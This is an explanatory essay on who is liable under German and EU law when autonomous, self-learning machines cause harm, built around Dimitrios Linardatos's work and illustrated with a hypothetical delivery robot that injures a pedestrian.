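# Dimitrios Linardatos on tort liability for damage caused by autonomous AI agents

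## Why harm caused by a self-learning machine may leave nobody liable

Tort law determines when a person who has suffered harm can claim compensation from someone else, even without a contract between them. German tort law mostly looks at human conduct, such as driving too fast, leaving a cellar door open or forgetting to service a machine. This approach is poorly suited to software that learns from experience and acts without a person approving each step. Dimitrios Linardatos, a German professor of private law, wrote one of the longest treatments of the problem, *Autonome und vernetzte Aktanten im Zivilrecht* ("Autonomous and Interconnected Agents in Civil Law", 2021). He uses the word *Aktant*, or actant, for a robot, software agent or similar technical system that acts without a human deciding each step. He examines who owes compensation when an actant does harm, and whether sometimes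 nobody does. A liability gap exists when the existing rules make no person liable for the harm or leave the victim unable to prove that anyone is.

Linardatos was born in Greece in 1984, studied law in Marburg and took his doctorate in Munich in 2013 with a thesis on liability in cashless payments. After two years at the law firm Hengeler Mueller he went to the University of Mannheim, which accepted the actants book as his habilitation, the second thesis that German universities expect of future professors. Since April 2023, according to the *Kurz-Vita* of the Universität des Saarlandes, he has held a chair in Saarbrücken for civil law, the law of digitalisation and business law. His work on responsibility for AI starts with a six-page article, *Künstliche Intelligenz und Verantwortung* (2019). His list of publications, the *Schriftenverzeichnis* (2025), also includes a short book on dilemmas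 in autonomous road traffic (2021), a submission to the European Commission's consultation on liability rules for the digital age, articles on the EU's AI regulation, and a 2024 article on how responsibility for high-risk AI shifts along the supply chain. The actants book, which won two prizes, reflects the law as of March 2021.

### How German law assigns a loss

By default, people bear their own losses. Linardatos cites the legal maxim for this, *casum sentit dominus* (roughly "the owner feels the accident"), at the start of his chapter on liability outside contract. A victim needs a legal ground to pass the loss on to someone else.

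Tort liability in German law is usually based on fault. Under § 823(1) of the Civil Code (Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch, BGB), anyone who intentionally or negligently, and unlawfully, injures another person's life, body, health, freedom, property or "other right" must pay for the resulting damage. This list does not include purely financial loss. Negligence means failing to take the care that ordinary dealings require. Courts apply an objective standard, so a driver who did his best but drove badly was still negligent. The courts have also developed duties of care (*Verkehrspflichten*) under this provision. Anyone who creates a source of danger, such as a building site or an icy path, must take the precautions that are necessary and that others can reasonably expect, but does not have to rule out every conceivable accident. The victim generally has to prove the injury, the careless conduct and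 the causal link between them.

Strict liability (*Gefährdungshaftung*) does not require carelessness. The law permits a dangerous but useful activity, and in return the person who runs it pays for the harm it causes. Parliament has introduced it statute by statute, for railways, motor vehicles and nuclear plants among others. On the traditional view, courts may not add to the list, a rule known as the enumeration principle. Linardatos doubts how firmly it binds, since he calls it the "supposed" principle in one of his headings, but most of the debate takes it as given.

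Whether a victim has a claim depends a good deal on the kind of machine that caused the harm. Wendehorst (2020), in *KI und Rechtsnormen der Haftbarkeit*, compares cars with robot lawnmowers. A car's keeper is liable without fault for harm from its operation, no matter who or what was steering, so Wendehorst sees no liability gap in autonomous driving. The dispute there is whether keepers should keep paying the insurance premiums once manufacturers cause most of the accidents. If a robot lawnmower runs over a child's foot, however, only the general rules on fault and manufacturers' liability apply.

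### The delivery robot

In a hypothetical case, a courier firm runs a delivery robot on city pavements. One company built the robot, another supplies its navigation software, and a third provides live map data. The robot adjusts its driving based on what it encounters on its rounds and on corrections from the firm's dispatchers. After four months, it swerves for no reason that anyone can reconstruct and breaks a pedestrian's hip. The firm had followed the instructions and kept the robot in good repair, and the suppliers had tested their products. The pedestrian's lawyer can find no careless act or omission, and no special strict liability statute covers this kind of machine.

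Linardatos opens the legal part of his book with a chapter on "gaps in responsibility and deficits of doctrine", which covers the autonomy risk, the association risk and the networking risk. Gunther Teubner, a Frankfurt legal theorist, had already used the same three-part scheme. *Digital Personhood* (Teubner 2018) sets it out briefly in English, and *Digitale Rechtssubjekte* (Teubner 2019) explains it at greater length.

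The autonomy risk is the risk that a system's own, unforeseen decision causes harm even though every human was careful. The delivery robot's swerve is an example. The court examines the conduct of the courier firm, the manufacturer and the programmers under § 823, and if all of them behaved correctly, none is liable under it. The robot has no legal duties, however bad its decision, because it is not a legal person. Teubner concludes that, outside contract, current law has no sanction when a software agent decides wrongly although the humans involved behaved correctly. That is too broad as a general statement, because Wendehorst's car keeper is liable even if careful. But it is true of the delivery robot, leaving manufacturers aside for the moment.

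Much depends here on what "autonomous" means, and lawyers use the word more modestly than philosophers do. Teubner ties it to decision under uncertainty and gives three conditions:

1. The program has to choose between alternatives.
2. It has to make the choice by optimising several criteria at once.
3. A programmer can neither explain the behaviour afterwards nor predict it, and can only correct it once it has happened.

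The robot meets all the conditions of the test. It could have stopped, kept straight on or swerved, and it was weighing punctuality against distance from obstacles. The software company can retrain it but cannot explain why it acted as it did. The test does not require consciousness, empathy, human-like intelligence or even the ability to learn. Teubner thinks it would be wrong to withhold liability until a program can make corrections without its programmers, because the purpose of liability is to compensate for harm.

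Linardatos likewise distinguishes legal from technical autonomy. Technical autonomy, for him, involves the abilities to adapt, decide, cooperate, learn and look ahead. He traces unpredictable behaviour to ordinary sources such as interacting algorithms, sensor tolerances and search methods that involve chance. For legal autonomy, he stresses that his analysis is functional, so it does not matter to him whether a machine has a will in the human sense. In discussing contracts, he also distinguishes a machine's general capacity for autonomy from its autonomy at a given moment. By that distinction, the courier firm's robot would be acting autonomously while it finds its own way, but not once a dispatcher takes over the controls.

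The dispatchers' involvement creates the association risk (*Verbundrisiko*), the risk that human and machine contributions are so interwoven that they cannot be told apart. For four months the dispatchers have made sensible corrections to steer the robot away from kerbs, prams and café tables. The robot generalised from these corrections, and the dispatchers came to rely on what it had learned and corrected it less. The swerve resulted from both. Teubner describes such a pairing as a distinct collective phenomenon, with preferences that belong neither to the people nor to the algorithm. Even without accepting his view, a court would have to attribute negligence to a particular person, and it may be impossible to identify the moment at which a dispatcher should have acted differently.

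The networking risk (*Vernetzungsrisiko*) is a problem of causation, because harm arises from the interaction of several connected systems and nobody can trace it to one. The map feed may have reported an obstruction that had already gone, the navigation software may have given a correct report too much weight, or the sensors may have misjudged the gap. Linardatos also mentions accumulation risk in this context, an insurers' term for the risk that a single cause sets off many losses, as when one bad map update could make the whole fleet swerve on the same morning.

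Under § 830(1) of the German Civil Code (BGB), if it is impossible to establish which of several people caused the damage, all of them are liable. But the rule applies only if each of them committed a wrongful act that could have caused it. It would therefore help the pedestrian if all three suppliers had been careless, but not if only one or none of them had been.

### Why the machine is not simply a tool

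Linardatos asks at the outset whether every machine, however independent of human will, must count as a tool or a medium of human intentions, so that some particular person is responsible for everything it does. That view is natural, since people answer for what they do with simpler tools such as hammers. He uses a later heading to announce his criticism of the "blanket" idea of the tool, and the word "blanket" leaves room for machines that really are tools.

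Linardatos's prologue reprints a parable from 1908 in which five philosophers wake after a hundred years and see an electric carriage. They know only horse-drawn carriages, so they look for the horse. One imagines a fictitious horse, and another credits the horses that the tram company used to own. A schoolboy tells them that force moves a carriage, whether it comes from a horse or from electricity. Linardatos compares the philosophers to lawyers who press something unfamiliar into legal structures they already know. On this reading, the horse is the human decision that lawyers expect to find behind every act. When software makes the final choice in a field such as driving, lawyers may be inventing a human decision to explain it.

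The parable is a warning about method and does not prove that anyone is going uncompensated. Teubner raises a more practical objection in his discussion of contracts. Under the prevailing doctrine, software cannot act, so a breach of contract has to be the operator's own. If the operator shows that it breached no duty, it is not liable and the customer bears the loss. The same holds in tort. Treating a machine as a tool does not guarantee that somebody will be liable, because the user of a tool is liable only for using it carelessly. If the delivery robot is a tool, the pedestrian has only the claim against the courier firm that has already failed.

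### Wagner's reply: courts can adapt the duties of care

Gerhard Wagner, a leading German tort scholar, sees much less of a problem. In a 2020 article in the journal *Versicherungsrecht*, he argued that general tort law is technology-neutral and that courts can adapt the duties of care to digital systems. His argument is strong, because § 823 is not limited to particular sources of danger. Since it came into force in 1900, judges have applied it to one new danger after another without waiting for legislation.

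The firm behind the delivery robot can be negligent even if no one could have foreseen this swerve on this street. It is enough that a careful firm would have expected a learning robot among pedestrians to do something dangerous sooner or later. The unpredictability that Teubner builds into his definition of autonomy is then a known danger, and firms have a duty to guard against known dangers. A court could require the firm to cap the robot's speed, freeze what it has learned until someone has tested it, keep logs, or keep it off crowded pavements. The duties would also become stricter with experience. The first unexplained swerve may be bad luck, but the firm is careless if it changes nothing before the second. On this view, the premise that no one was careless assumes that the courts have already decided what care requires and have set a rather low standard.

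Linardatos concedes part of this, writing that current practice seems to get by with the inherited concepts of attribution and citing Gerald Spindler, another sceptic. But he argues that current practice does not settle whether those concepts need to be widened for future developments. That is a weak reply to Wagner because it defends the inquiry but leaves open whether there is a liability gap. Teubner reports that in tort, unlike in contract, most authors see a considerable gap and want legislation, though majority opinion does not establish that the gap exists either.

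Even adapted duties of care would leave some harm uncompensated. Linardatos discusses what he calls residual losses together with a formula that economists of law often use to describe negligence, named after the American judge Learned Hand. Under this formula, a person is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent, that is, if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the reduction in the probability of an accident and L the size of the loss. Suppose, with invented figures, that an extra sensor costs €500 per robot per year and lowers the yearly chance of a serious injury from 3 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000, and that such an injury costs €300,000. The sensor then prevents €30 of expected harm per robot per year. German courts do not calculate like this, especially where people get hurt, but they do ask what is reasonable, and a firm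 that leaves the sensor out may well have done everything reasonable. The remaining expected harm is €90 per robot per year, or €90,000 for a fleet of a thousand, and under § 823 the injured pedestrians bear it.

A liability gap therefore remains if learning machines still cause some harm that no reasonable precaution would have prevented, or if precautions were lacking but victims cannot prove it. Courts could close this gap by making duties of care so strict that every accident counts as a breach, but that would introduce strict liability under the name of negligence, which the enumeration principle is supposed to prevent.

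A human courier who pushes a handcart into a passer-by without looking is negligent, and the passer-by has a claim against him. If the firm sends a robot instead, the same movement gives rise to no such claim, and pedestrians lose a protection they used to have. This comparison is the best answer to someone who sides with Wagner and could still accept the remaining gaps in liability because victims have always borne the loss from accidents that were nobody's fault. Teubner makes this argument from equal treatment for contracts, where a business answers for the mistakes of the people it uses to perform them and should not escape liability by using software instead. The argument applies reasonably well to accidents like the courier's, but only for tasks that people used to do and where a person making the same mistake would have been careless. Even then, the pedestrian goes uncompensated only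 if the companies behind the robot, its software and its map data also escape liability, and they can be liable for defective products without having been careless.

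## What manufacturers answer for, and what they do not

Under German law, a manufacturer can owe compensation on two grounds. Under § 823 BGB, it pays for careless design, production or instructions. Since a 1968 judgment about a chicken vaccine, victims have not had to prove what went wrong inside the factory. Under the Product Liability Act, which implements a 1985 EU directive, the manufacturer pays for injuries from a defective product even if nobody was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect.

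Linardatos defends this liability for makers of autonomous systems before he turns to its gaps. His index lists the "cheapest cost avoider", an economists' term for whoever can prevent a loss at the lowest cost, in the middle of that defence. The argument can be reconstructed with a delivery robot that weighs punctuality against distance from obstacles. Pedestrians have no influence on that weighting, and the courier firm has a little, through its choice of routes and hours. The manufacturer can change the weighting in every robot it has sold, and has a reason to do so if it pays for the accidents. Wagner (2025), in *EU-Produkthaftung 2.0*, similarly argues that liability should follow control. The driver of an ordinary car decides on speed and direction, but in a self-driving car the company that developed the software makes those decisions.

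This liability is less strict than it sounds because, as Wagner points out, harm alone does not make a product defective. For design defects, courts in effect ask what safety measures a reasonable manufacturer would have taken in advance, which is close to a negligence test. Only manufacturing defects, where a single item departs from the maker's own specifications, involve no such test. So if a robot hurts someone but was as safe as anyone could expect, its maker is not liable.

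### The gaps under the 1985 directive

Linardatos lists five gaps in his table of contents, the first of which is the exemption for development risks. Under this exemption, a manufacturer is not liable if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Wagner sees the exemption as one of the traces of negligence law in a directive that took nine years to negotiate. The exemption covers more when machines can learn, because some of their behaviour develops only from what they encounter in use.

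Courts ask whether a product was defective when it went on the market, but a robot that was safe then may later learn something dangerous. In *Digitale Dienste analog gedacht?*, a lecture at the University of Salzburg, Linardatos (2025) calls this focus on the time of market entry partly unsuitable for products that learn.

There is also a gap in liability when customers buy hardware and software separately. A robot with built-in software is one product, and its maker answers for every part, including parts from suppliers. If the customer combines one company's robot with another's software, neither company has made the whole. The software company might not be liable at all, since the 1985 directive covered only movable things and electricity. Many German authors avoided this problem by treating the disk or USB stick as the product, but that doesn't work for downloads. The EU's Court of Justice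 also rejected the underlying idea in 2021, when it held in a case about bad health advice that a newspaper is a product but the information in it is not.

The directive did not cover data services, such as a live map feed, because they were services. Linardatos criticises this "blanket" exclusion and adds a digression on interpreting EU law by its purpose, so he apparently thought courts could have included some of these services without new legislation.

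Victims also had to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link. When components were sold separately, victims had to show which one had failed, and according to Linardatos, the networking risk complicates that proof further. The directive did not require manufacturers to monitor or retrofit products after sale. German courts derive a duty to monitor from § 823, but a manufacturer breaches it only by being careless.

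In Salzburg, Linardatos cited the 547 product liability actions brought in the whole EU between 2000 and 2016, about 32 a year, to show how little the old directive mattered in practice. The figure is weaker evidence of a liability gap than it looks, because victims could also sue under national tort law, and Wagner thinks most consumer products are quite safe. It does not separate people who had no need to sue from those who saw no chance of winning.

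### An end manufacturer by legal fiction

Linardatos's book proposes a fictional end manufacturer for cases where the parts of a product are sold separately. The index lists this fiction on page 298, together with the channelling of liability, the link between control and liability, and the transaction costs of recourse between manufacturers. These entries suggest that the law would treat one company as if it had made the finished product. The victim would sue only that company, which would then recover what it could from the others. The companies are better placed than an injured pedestrian to argue about who was at fault, because they have the logs and often have contracts with one another.

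It is hard to decide which company should be liable. A victim can find the hardware maker most easily, because its name is on the robot, but it may know nothing about the software that a customer installs later. If it were liable, it would also have to raise the price of every robot to cover the worst software on the market, so customers with safe software would subsidise the rest. Linardatos seems to recognise this problem, since his index lists "unwanted" cross-subsidies on the next page.

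### Software, connected services and control

The replacement is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on liability for defective products* (2024), which member states must turn into national law by 9 December 2026. Hausding (2026), in *Abstimmung über Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, reported that the German Bundestag had scheduled its vote for 8 October. The press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026) reported that the Bundestag had passed the Act that week. Nicolas (2026), in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*, reports that the new rules apply from 9 December, so they are not yet in force as of 5 December 2026. The 1985 rules will still matter for years because they continue to govern products that reached the market before 9 December.

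The new directive closes the gap for commercial software. Article 4 defines software as a product, whether the customer downloads it or uses it over the internet. Recital 13 of the German text (Europäische Union, *Richtlinie über die Haftung für fehlerhafte Produkte*, 2024) expressly names AI systems and treats their providers as manufacturers. Free, open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside any commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is liable for it.

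The gap is much narrower for data services. The directive covers a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product could not perform one of its functions, and treats it as a component. The provider is liable for a defect in the service, and so is the product's manufacturer if the service was within its control. Control is defined broadly, and it is enough that the manufacturer authorised or consented to the connection, or that it can still supply software updates.

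Linardatos's main thesis in Salzburg was that these rules concentrate liability on the end manufacturer. The manufacturer is liable even for services that it did not develop but knowingly made accessible through its product. He argues that it can have control over a service without being able to alter it. In his view, its free decision made a source of danger worse, because its product lets the service act on the physical world. He justifies concentrating liability on the manufacturer by arguing that usually only the manufacturer has an overview of the whole product.

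This achieves nearly what the fictional end manufacturer was meant to achieve, but it bases liability on something the company actually did. The rule is fairer than a fiction that holds a company liable for a combination it had no say in, because the manufacturer can choose which services to admit, test them and demand indemnities from their providers. But part of the old gap remains, because if a customer combines robot and software without the manufacturer's consent, each company is liable only for its own product, and the victim again has to find out which product failed. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent merely by making a connection technically possible, recommending certain brands or failing to prohibit others.

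Sometimes the customer counts as a manufacturer. The definition includes anyone who develops or produces a product for their own use, which might cover a courier firm that assembles its robots from separate parts. A company is also liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control and then puts it into service.

The directive does not cover pure information, so an e-book with wrong advice is not a product. Linardatos thinks a set of training data is not a product either, because a computer cannot execute it. He makes an exception for systems that keep learning, where a continuing supply of training data may resemble the traffic data that a navigation system receives. He wants to decide such cases by how the product uses the information, and he finds the directive's example of traffic data imprecise.

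Linardatos distinguishes between information that people interpret and information that machines run. His lecture opens with four lines of code that send a robot arm to a position and stop it. A reader may doubt a bad instruction in a book, but every robot that receives a faulty command will carry it out, so one error can cause a series of accidents. Linardatos sees no need for a general liability for information when a doctor makes a wrong diagnosis because of a faulty AI analysis. The patient has a contractual claim, and the software is subject to the safety rules for medical devices.

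### Development risks, proof and updates

Article 11(1)(e) keeps the development-risk defence but narrows it. The manufacturer must now account for the state of knowledge throughout the period in which the product was within its control, not just on the day of sale. If researchers discover a weakness in a navigation method two years after the sale, a company that can still send updates can no longer rely on what it knew at the start. But if nobody could have discovered the defect at any point in that period, the victim gets nothing from the manufacturer.

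Manufacturers can no longer argue that a defect arose only after the product went on the market if it stems from software, updates or related services within their control. Article 11(2) removes only this defence, so the development-risk defence remains. Under Article 18, however, member states may keep existing rules that exclude the development-risk defence. They may also introduce new exclusions for specific categories of product if these are proportionate and serve the public interest.

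Whether the defence protects makers of learning machines will depend on how courts describe the defect. A court could describe it narrowly, as this robot's tendency to swerve at a certain pattern of shadows, which perhaps nobody could have discovered. It could also describe the defect broadly, as the risk that a robot will learn something dangerous if it goes on learning among pedestrians without limits, which is easy to foresee. On the broader description, the defence would seldom succeed against a claim about unpredictable learning. The broader description seems better, because Article 7 requires courts to consider a product's ability to continue learning when they assess its safety. Otherwise, a manufacturer could escape liability by pointing to the unpredictability it had built in.

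The directive makes it much easier for victims to prove their claims. Someone who presents a plausible claim can require the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits for proportionality and trade secrets. The court presumes a defect if the defendant refuses, if the product breached a mandatory safety rule that protects against the kind of harm in question, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage in ordinary use. Linardatos adds that not every malfunction can be enough. The court also presumes that a defect caused the damage if such a defect typically leads to that kind of damage. The defendant may rebut all of these presumptions.

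Under Article 10(4), a victim who even after disclosure faces excessive difficulties in proving a defect or a causal link, for instance because the technology is complex, need only show that the defect or link is "likely". Linardatos takes this to mean less than a predominant probability. Wagner wants a threshold above 50 per cent, because applying the presumption usually decides the case, and he asked the German legislature to specify this. The word "likely" fits Wagner's reading better. Even his threshold would make proof much easier for victims, because German civil courts normally require full conviction.

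The dispute matters most when several systems interact. Suppose, with invented figures, that an expert sees a 30 per cent chance that the map feed caused an accident, 25 per cent that the navigation software did, 15 per cent that the sensors did, and 30 per cent that there was no defect. A victim who sues only the map company fails on Wagner's standard but may succeed on Linardatos's. A victim who sues a manufacturer that authorised all three components meets both standards, because the chance that some part of the product was defective is 70 per cent. Concentrating liability on that manufacturer therefore removes much of the networking risk for the victim, even though nobody can say which component failed.

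Linardatos doubts whether the burden is fair to service providers because, he argues, they face heavy procedural duties but do not necessarily know more about the product than the injured person does. A company that sells map data to dozens of robot makers may not know how any of their robots uses it. The manufacturer of the whole product has less reason to complain, since it chose the components and could require its suppliers to keep records. Linardatos also asks whether parties and courts will overuse the presumptions.

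The directive only partly makes up for the missing duty to monitor and retrofit products. A manufacturer is liable if a product within its control becomes unsafe for lack of a necessary software update. Victims cannot demand the update itself, but they can claim for the harm its absence causes. Wagner notes that, beyond this, the directive contains no duty to monitor products or react to dangers. Worn brakes or a poorly placed sensor may need a mechanic, and if the hardware met the required standard when it was sold, § 823 governs any failure to recall it. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, even if the manufacturer keeps updating it.

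Wagner calls the reform a great achievement and prefers it to new rules aimed at users. He mainly regrets that it remains tied to consumer protection. If a defect causes the delivery robot to damage a private car, the owner can claim under the directive, but the owner of a van used only for business cannot claim for the same damage. Wagner urged Germany to extend protection to business property, as France did under the old directive. The directive also still excludes purely financial losses.

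### The delivery robot under old and new law

Suppose the robot went into service in August 2026 and breaks the pedestrian's hip in December. The old law applies. If the robot's maker built in the navigation software, it is liable for that software, but the pedestrian has to prove that the defect already existed in August, before the robot spent four months learning. If the courier firm bought the software separately, its developer can argue that a download is not a product. The map company can argue that it supplied a service. A claim under § 823 still fails because there was no careless act.

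If the same robot first reaches the market in January 2027, with software and a map feed that its maker has authorised, the maker is liable for a defect in any of the three. It cannot rely on the robot having been safe in January, because it can still send updates. The pedestrian can demand the logs, and if they don't show why the robot swerved, her lawyer can argue that swerving into someone on an open pavement is an obvious malfunction.

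The dispatchers' corrections do not help the maker much. Article 13 does not reduce its liability to the pedestrian when someone else's conduct contributed to the accident. The firm also did not substantially modify the robot by training it, at least if the maker had foreseen such training in its risk assessment.

The maker can still win if it shows that the robot swerved despite having every safeguard that people were entitled to expect, including a speed cap and limits on what it could learn. The robot then has no defect, so the maker does not need the development-risk defence. The pedestrian has no claim under the directive against any of the suppliers, and she bears the loss herself unless German law makes the courier firm liable without fault.

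## Whether the operator should be liable without fault

If the delivery robot was as safe as people could expect, the pedestrian with the broken hip has no claim against its maker. That leaves the courier firm, which sent the robot out and earns money with it. It is the operator, meaning the person or firm that uses a system for its own purposes. German law has no general rule that makes operators liable without fault. But the Civil Code has several rules under which one person pays for harm done by a helper, a child, an animal or a building. German authors have proposed extending nearly all of these rules to machines by analogy. Lawyers accept an analogy if parliament left a gap unintentionally and the new case resembles the regulated one in the ways relevant to the rule.

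### Helpers and children

Under § 831 BGB, anyone who gives a task to a helper is liable if the helper unlawfully injures someone while carrying it out. The principal avoids liability if it proves that it chose, instructed and supervised the helper carefully, or that such care would not have prevented the harm. Hacker explains in *Verhaltens- und Wissenszurechnung beim Einsatz von Künstlicher Intelligenz* that the drafters of the code decided against a general rule making employers liable for their staff. A principal is therefore liable only for its own fault, though it bears the burden of proof.

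There is a good case for applying this rule to the delivery robot, because the firm has given it a courier's job and a pedestrian knows no more about how the firm supervises its robots than about how it supervises its couriers. Mayrhofer (2023), in *Außervertragliche Haftung für fremde Autonomie*, reports Hacker's argument that § 831 does not require fault on the helper's part, which answers the objection that a robot cannot be at fault. Beckers and Teubner, in *Digitale Aktanten, Hybride, Schwärme*, take the parallel further by proposing a separate principal-agent liability for autonomous software agents.

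Mayrhofer, whose book compares human, animal and technical agents, rejects the analogy for two reasons. The first is that § 831 presumes fault because principals can usually predict what their helpers will do. They can question a helper, watch her work and infer how she will behave. Most users of a learning machine lack the technical knowledge to predict what it will do. Experts may have that knowledge, but § 831 does not distinguish between experts and laypeople.

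Her other reason is that a human helper's mistake suggests that the principal chose or supervised the helper badly, whereas machines make different mistakes from people and often do things no person could do. She allows a possible exception for machines that do a human task in nearly the same way, such as cleaning robots. The delivery robot arguably belongs there too, and a courier firm with dispatchers and four months of records is hardly a layperson. Even so, the pedestrian would gain little from § 831, because the firm does not have to pay if it can prove that it supervised the robot properly.

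The rule on supervised children, § 832, has the same weakness. Parents are liable for harm their child does unless they prove that they supervised the child properly or that the harm would have happened anyway. The rule also requires a legal duty to supervise, and no statute imposes a general duty of this kind on users of machines. The draft EU regulation on AI required human oversight, but Mayrhofer doubts that this requirement was specific enough to count as such a duty.

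### Animals, buildings and cars

Animals look like a better model, because they perceive, learn and surprise their keepers. Under § 833, the keeper of a pet is liable without fault if it injures someone. The victim doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless or that the animal meant to cause harm. But if a domestic animal serves its keeper's work or livelihood, as a farmer's cow does, the keeper can escape liability by proving due care. Parliament added this exception in 1908.

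The split between pets and working animals produces odd results for machines. The delivery robot would count as a working animal, so a careful courier firm would again pay nothing. A robot dog kept for fun would count as a pet, so its owner would be liable without fault. The owner of one toy would face stricter liability than the operator of a thousand delivery robots. Some authors consider borrowing only the rule on working animals. Mayrhofer objects that users of useful machines would then have to prove their care, while someone injured by a toy would have to prove its owner's carelessness.

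§ 836 makes the possessor of a building liable if it collapses or parts of it fall off because of faulty construction or poor maintenance, unless the possessor proves due care. Applying this rule to machines would spare victims from having to show whether a defect arose with the maker or with the operator. However, Mayrhofer points out that users are normally entitled to trust that a product is free of defects, so a defect is weak evidence that the user was careless. The analogy also does not help the pedestrian if the robot had no defect, which is when she most needs a claim against the firm.

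Only the rule for vehicle keepers, § 7 of the Road Traffic Act (StVG), would clearly help her. Wendehorst's point about self-driving cars rests on this rule, which makes keepers liable however careful they were, except in cases of force majeure. But extending it to machines in general would create a new strict liability by analogy, which the enumeration principle forbids on the traditional view.

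In *Autonome Systeme und deliktische Haftung* (2020), Thöne would adapt fault-based liability rather than abandon it. He draws up specific duties of care for manufacturers, users and third parties. According to Mayrhofer, he would reverse the burden of proof for professional users whose know-how and control match a manufacturer's. Mayrhofer would let courts reverse it case by case, depending on how far the user could control the machine. Both solutions help victims who cannot prove carelessness, but not victims who were harmed without any carelessness.

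Linardatos announces a "methodological" criticism of the German proposals, and his index lists the autonomy risk and the networking risk on the pages where he makes it. His argument can be reconstructed as follows. The analogies to helpers, animals and buildings rest on outward resemblance. A delivery robot resembles a courier, a working animal and a vehicle at once, so resemblance gives a court no reason to prefer one analogy over another. Each analogy also brings in conditions that parliament wrote for a different problem. And each assumes a single helper, animal or building, so it fits badly when several connected systems cause the harm.

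### Why contract law is different

In contract law, Linardatos uses an analogy to human helpers. Under § 278 BGB, a party to a contract is responsible for the fault of the people it uses to perform the contract as if the fault were its own, even if it supervised them carefully. Hacker gives the example of a company that sends a robot to clean a customer's flat. The robot's neural network mistakes a table with a tree-shaped stand for a tree further away, so the robot bumps into the table and breaks a €500 vase. Nobody could have foreseen this particular error, but the company can still be liable if § 278 applies by analogy.

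Because § 278 refers to the helper's fault, Hacker looks for a functional equivalent of fault in machines and discusses both a human and a machine-specific standard. Linardatos considers this unsuitable and takes the duties from the contract instead. A court would then ask whether the company cleaned the flat without damaging its contents, as it had undertaken to do. This seems the better approach, because the court does not have to decide how well a neural network should have recognised the table.

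He supports the analogy with what he calls the responsibility triangle of manufacturer, operator and injured party. It serves partly to limit the manufacturer's liability by assigning some risks to the operator. The manufacturer decides how a machine works, while the operator decides where, when and for what purpose to use it. If the manufacturer had to pay for all damage, the operator would have no financial reason to keep the robot out of a flat full of vases.

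If the helper were human, the employer could sue this fourth party, and the threat of liability might make the helper more careful. Neither applies to a robot, which has no money and does not fear lawsuits. Linardatos replies that the employer's claim against the helper matters little and that § 278 does not depend on incentives modelled on human beings. His reply is plausible, since few companies recover much money from helpers such as cleaners.

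The same analogy need not hold in tort. The cleaning company chose its customer, promised a result and could include the cost of breakages in its price. The courier firm had no contract with the pedestrian from which a court could derive the robot's duties. Parliament also set different rules for the two situations, and § 831 expressly lets principals who took care escape liability. If a court applied § 278 to the courier firm, the firm would be more strictly liable for a robot than for a human courier.

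### How much the operator uses the machine

Linardatos therefore needs an independent reason for making operators strictly liable in tort. He rejects several common ones, and his likely reasons are easy to reconstruct:

- The novelty of the danger is a poor ground because a new machine may be safer than what it replaces, and no machine stays new.
- The operator's benefit does not single out the operator, because the manufacturer and the customers benefit too.
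- The operator's closeness to the machine is only "supposed", in his word. A courier firm may understand the navigation software no better than the pedestrian does, so her difficulties of proof are no reason to pick the firm.

Linardatos also rejects an "idea of belonging together" (*Zusammengehörigkeitsgedanke*). He uses the same term when discussing separately sold components, so it may concern operators who combine them.

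The ground he accepts for liability without fault is control of the activity level, meaning how much someone engages in an activity rather than how carefully they do it. The argument comes from *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), by the American law and economics scholar Steven Shavell. Courts can judge whether a driver was going too fast, but rarely have the information to judge whether the trip was worth making. Under fault-based liability, someone who takes due care therefore pays nothing, however often they repeat the activity.

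Suppose the courier firm could run its robot for an extra hour a day, which would earn €5 after costs and, despite full care, cause €8 of expected harm to pedestrians. Under fault-based liability, the firm keeps the €5 and the pedestrians bear the €8, so it runs the robot despite the net loss of €3. Under strict liability, the firm also expects to pay €8 in compensation, so it would lose €3 and doesn't run the robot. If the hour earned €10, the firm would run the robot under either rule, but under strict liability it would also compensate the people it injured. This fits a 2019 remark by Linardatos, which Zech quotes, that responsibility compensates for acting under uncertainty.

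Strict liability for the manufacturer would not have the same effect if the manufacturer sold robots at a fixed price. Suppose one customer runs a robot for 500 hours a year and another for 3,000, and each hour causes €1 of expected harm. For each year of use, the manufacturer would add the average expected harm, €1,750, to the price of every robot. The first customer would pay €1,250 a year too much and the second €1,250 too little, and neither would pay more for an extra hour. Linardatos's index lists cross-subsidies and the activity level on the same page.

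This argument is weaker if manufacturers charge by the hour, as companies that supply software over the internet easily can. They could include the expected harm in the hourly fee, and operators would then take that harm into account without being liable themselves. But manufacturers would need to know how dangerous each place of use was, and operators usually know this better. Linardatos's index lists this "knowledge of deployment" (*Einsatzwissen*) just after the activity level.

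A harder objection is that strict liability for robots alone could push a firm towards a more dangerous alternative. Suppose a human courier with a handcart, also taking full care, would cause €10 of expected harm in that hour. The firm would not have to pay for this harm, so it could choose the courier even though the robot is safer. Shavell also recognised that strict liability gives victims no reason to reduce their own activity. That matters little for pedestrians, since nobody wants them to walk less, but the problem of more dangerous alternatives remains unless robots are clearly more dangerous than the people they replace.

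### A rule for machines that no special statute covers

Linardatos proposes that parliament make operators strictly liable under a catch-all rule (*Auffangtatbestand*) that would apply only where no special statute covers the field. Self-driving cars would stay under the Road Traffic Act, so victims could not use the new rule to avoid that Act's limits on compensation. Linardatos gives special statutes priority out of respect for parliament's existing choices and because he values settled legal practice. The rule would mainly matter for new technologies, and his index mentions nanotechnology and molecular robots.

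He derives the conditions of the rule from values common to the existing strict liability statutes. The delivery robot meets them fairly well:

- There must be a risk that is typical of this kind of machine. Learning robots sometimes move in ways that nobody foresaw.
- The risk must be widespread or serious enough. A fleet meets thousands of people a day and can break bones.
- The people affected cannot avoid the risk, and society expects them to put up with it. Pedestrians have to use the pavement.
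- The risk must be lasting. Here it remains even when the firm takes every reasonable precaution.
- The operator must have created the source of danger and must control both it and the activity. The firm put the robot on the street and decides its hours and routes, though not each movement.
- The operator must be a suitable person to hold liable. The firm can include the cost in its delivery charges.

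The last condition becomes difficult when people rent machines for short periods, and Linardatos devotes a separate part of the book to the sharing economy. A customer who rents a robot for an afternoon decides how long it runs, but the rental company maintains it and can insure the whole fleet. The activity-level argument works whether the customer or the company is the operator, provided the company charges by time or distance.

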